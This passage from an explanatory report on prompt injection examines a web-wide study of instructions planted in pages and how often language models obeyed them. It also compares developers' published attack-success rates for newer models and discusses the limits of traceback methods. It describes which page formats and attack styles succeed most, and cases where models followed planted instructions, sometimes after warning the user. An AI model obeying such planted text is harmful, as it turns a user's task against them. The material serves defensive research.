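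This placement affects whether an attack can reach a RAG system. A system that stores only the main text of each page discards the headers and comments, along with any instructions in them. The traceback tests skip this step because the researchers put the malicious text directly into the document or database. The researchers also usually plant three or five copies, whereas 83% of the affected web pages contain just one instruction.

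The study also provides some evidence on how long planted text survives, which experiments with fixed databases can't measure. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in Common Crawl. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

Those figures probably exaggerate how long a typical instruction lasts, because they start from pages that still had one in October 2025 and leave out any instructions planted and removed before then. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026 to check instructions in visible parts of the page's code, about a third of those instructions were gone, often because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

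Long-lived instructions on the web do not show that an attacker's text would last in somebody else's database, because most of them belong to the site's own operator, who has no reason to remove them. A false sentence in Wikipedia or a company manual has to survive other people's corrections. Comments and other user contributions made up only 1.4% of the instructions, too few to reveal much about how long text lasts when other people can remove it.

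### Do the planted instructions work?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey these texts. They chose 100 distinct instructions, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read all the outputs.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
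| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form. Khodayari and colleagues explain that a page's code shows a model that a sentence is hidden, while plain text makes it look like any other sentence. The same loss of information helped the hidden instruction in the AttnTrace case study work when a program converted the PDF. The low rates for the two longest forms are partly misleading, because some models could not process that much text and failed before they could follow any instruction.

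On plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the instructions and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. These rates are far below the 77% that the Base Attack achieved against a small Llama model in the traceback tests. Most of that gap is probably because the planted instruction in those tests names the user's question and supplies an answer to it, so obeying it looks much like doing the task. A demand for random numbers in the middle of a request for a summary is easier to recognise as out of place.

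Another, simpler possible reason is that the instruction may never have reached the model in some of the plain-text trials, because converting a page to plain text removes its headers, comments and metadata. If so, the success rate among instructions that did reach the model was higher than 3.9%.

As a very rough estimate, if one page in 124,000 is affected and the success rate is 3.9%, a model reading random pages as plain text would follow a planted instruction about once in three million pages. Real assistants don't read pages at random, and their exposure would depend on the subject. Rates were low among the 10,000 most popular sites overall, but job listings, shopping and web hosting had more planted instructions than other subjects, even on some popular sites, so an assistant that helps people find work would encounter them more often than one that checks the weather.

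In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as the page instructed. The commercial closed models detected planted instructions most often, in 25% of trials, and followed them in 0.6%.

### What scans and case reports miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their list of phrases can miss instructions in other languages or in disguised wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google's scan used the same archive and also began with a list of phrases. The two studies would tend to miss the same texts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

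The near absence of data theft in these scans is also weak evidence that it is rare, because nobody outside a company can scan its email or chat channels. An attacker who wants the company's secrets would do better to email its staff or post in those channels, as in the Slack disclosure, than to publish a web page and wait.

Knowledge corruption is even harder to count than prompt injection. Planted instructions contain telltale phrases, but a false passage about a product or person looks like any other, so finding it requires knowing the facts. Neither study measured false statements planted to mislead AI systems.

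Case reports are also biased towards attacks that are easy to notice. The pizza answer became famous because it was absurd. If the joke had recommended a slightly wrong oven temperature, people would have attributed the poor result to their ovens. A small count of known incidents is therefore as consistent with many unnoticed attacks as with few attacks.

### How newer models fare in developers' tests

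Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection when they release a model. The results depend heavily on the model's task and the number of attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

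The network log study left open whether repeated attempts are independent, and these numbers suggest they are not. If they were, a 17.8% chance per attempt would give the attacker a 95% chance of success within 15 attempts and near certainty within 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, far higher than for a single attempt but lower than independence predicts. This suggests that attacks failed every time in some situations and succeeded quickly in others.

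Later models did better. The table shows results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, as reported by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the agency Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Gray Swan test comes from an outside security firm, while OpenAI ran its own tests.

| Test | Model | Attack success |
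| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
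| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |

Both companies have released newer models since these tests. The improvement is clear within a single test: on the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 allowed fewer than half as many successful attacks as Opus 4.8. Results from different tests are much harder to compare. Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in one coding test, while the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in another. The most likely explanation is that the attacks had become stronger, not that the model had become weaker.

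The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. OpenAI's figures are shares of attack attempts, and TechRepublic stresses that they are not the probability of a breach in real use. If Fable 5's 0.41% is also a share of attempts, 200 attempts at one scenario would produce 0.8 successes on average, so a patient attacker would often succeed at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far safer.

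OpenAI's results also show that indirect attacks are much harder to defend against than direct ones. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of them, and its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times as high.

### Setting those results beside the traceback tests

The victim models in the traceback studies were much easier to mislead. Even on GPT-5, the newest of them, the Base Attack succeeded for 60% of queries. Some of the difference between 60% and about 3% is surely due to developers' progress, but the tests measure different things, so the difference doesn't show how much developers have reduced the problem.

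Developers mainly worry about agents that take harmful actions, such as sending private files to a stranger. The attacks in traceback studies instead try to make the model give a short wrong answer to the user's question, which looks harmless. Training a model to refuse suspicious actions may do little against a sentence that seems to offer the information the user requested.

Independent tests from 2026 suggest that an attack's success still depends heavily on the task. Planted instructions usually worked in Karanjai and colleagues' study of network logs. In *MemoryDojo*, a tuned text affected up to 46% of later tasks on GPT-5.6-Luna, the model with the lowest failure rate in OpenAI's indirect injection tests. A basic text affected at most 5% once the agent had a long harmless history.

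If models keep getting more resistant, traceback methods will have fewer and different prompt injections to investigate. The attacks that still succeed against a model like Opus 5 are those an attacker has adapted over many attempts. The standard traceback tests mostly use fixed wordings from 2022 and 2023, so the methods' near-perfect scores come largely from attacks that newer models may already ignore. AttnTrace and TracLLM might do equally well on adapted attacks, but an attack that gets past a model's training could also leave a less obvious trace.

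None of the developers' figures above covers false documents, which can mislead a model without containing instructions. A 0% success rate for prompt injection in a system card doesn't show how often the same model would repeat a false claim from a page it was asked to read.
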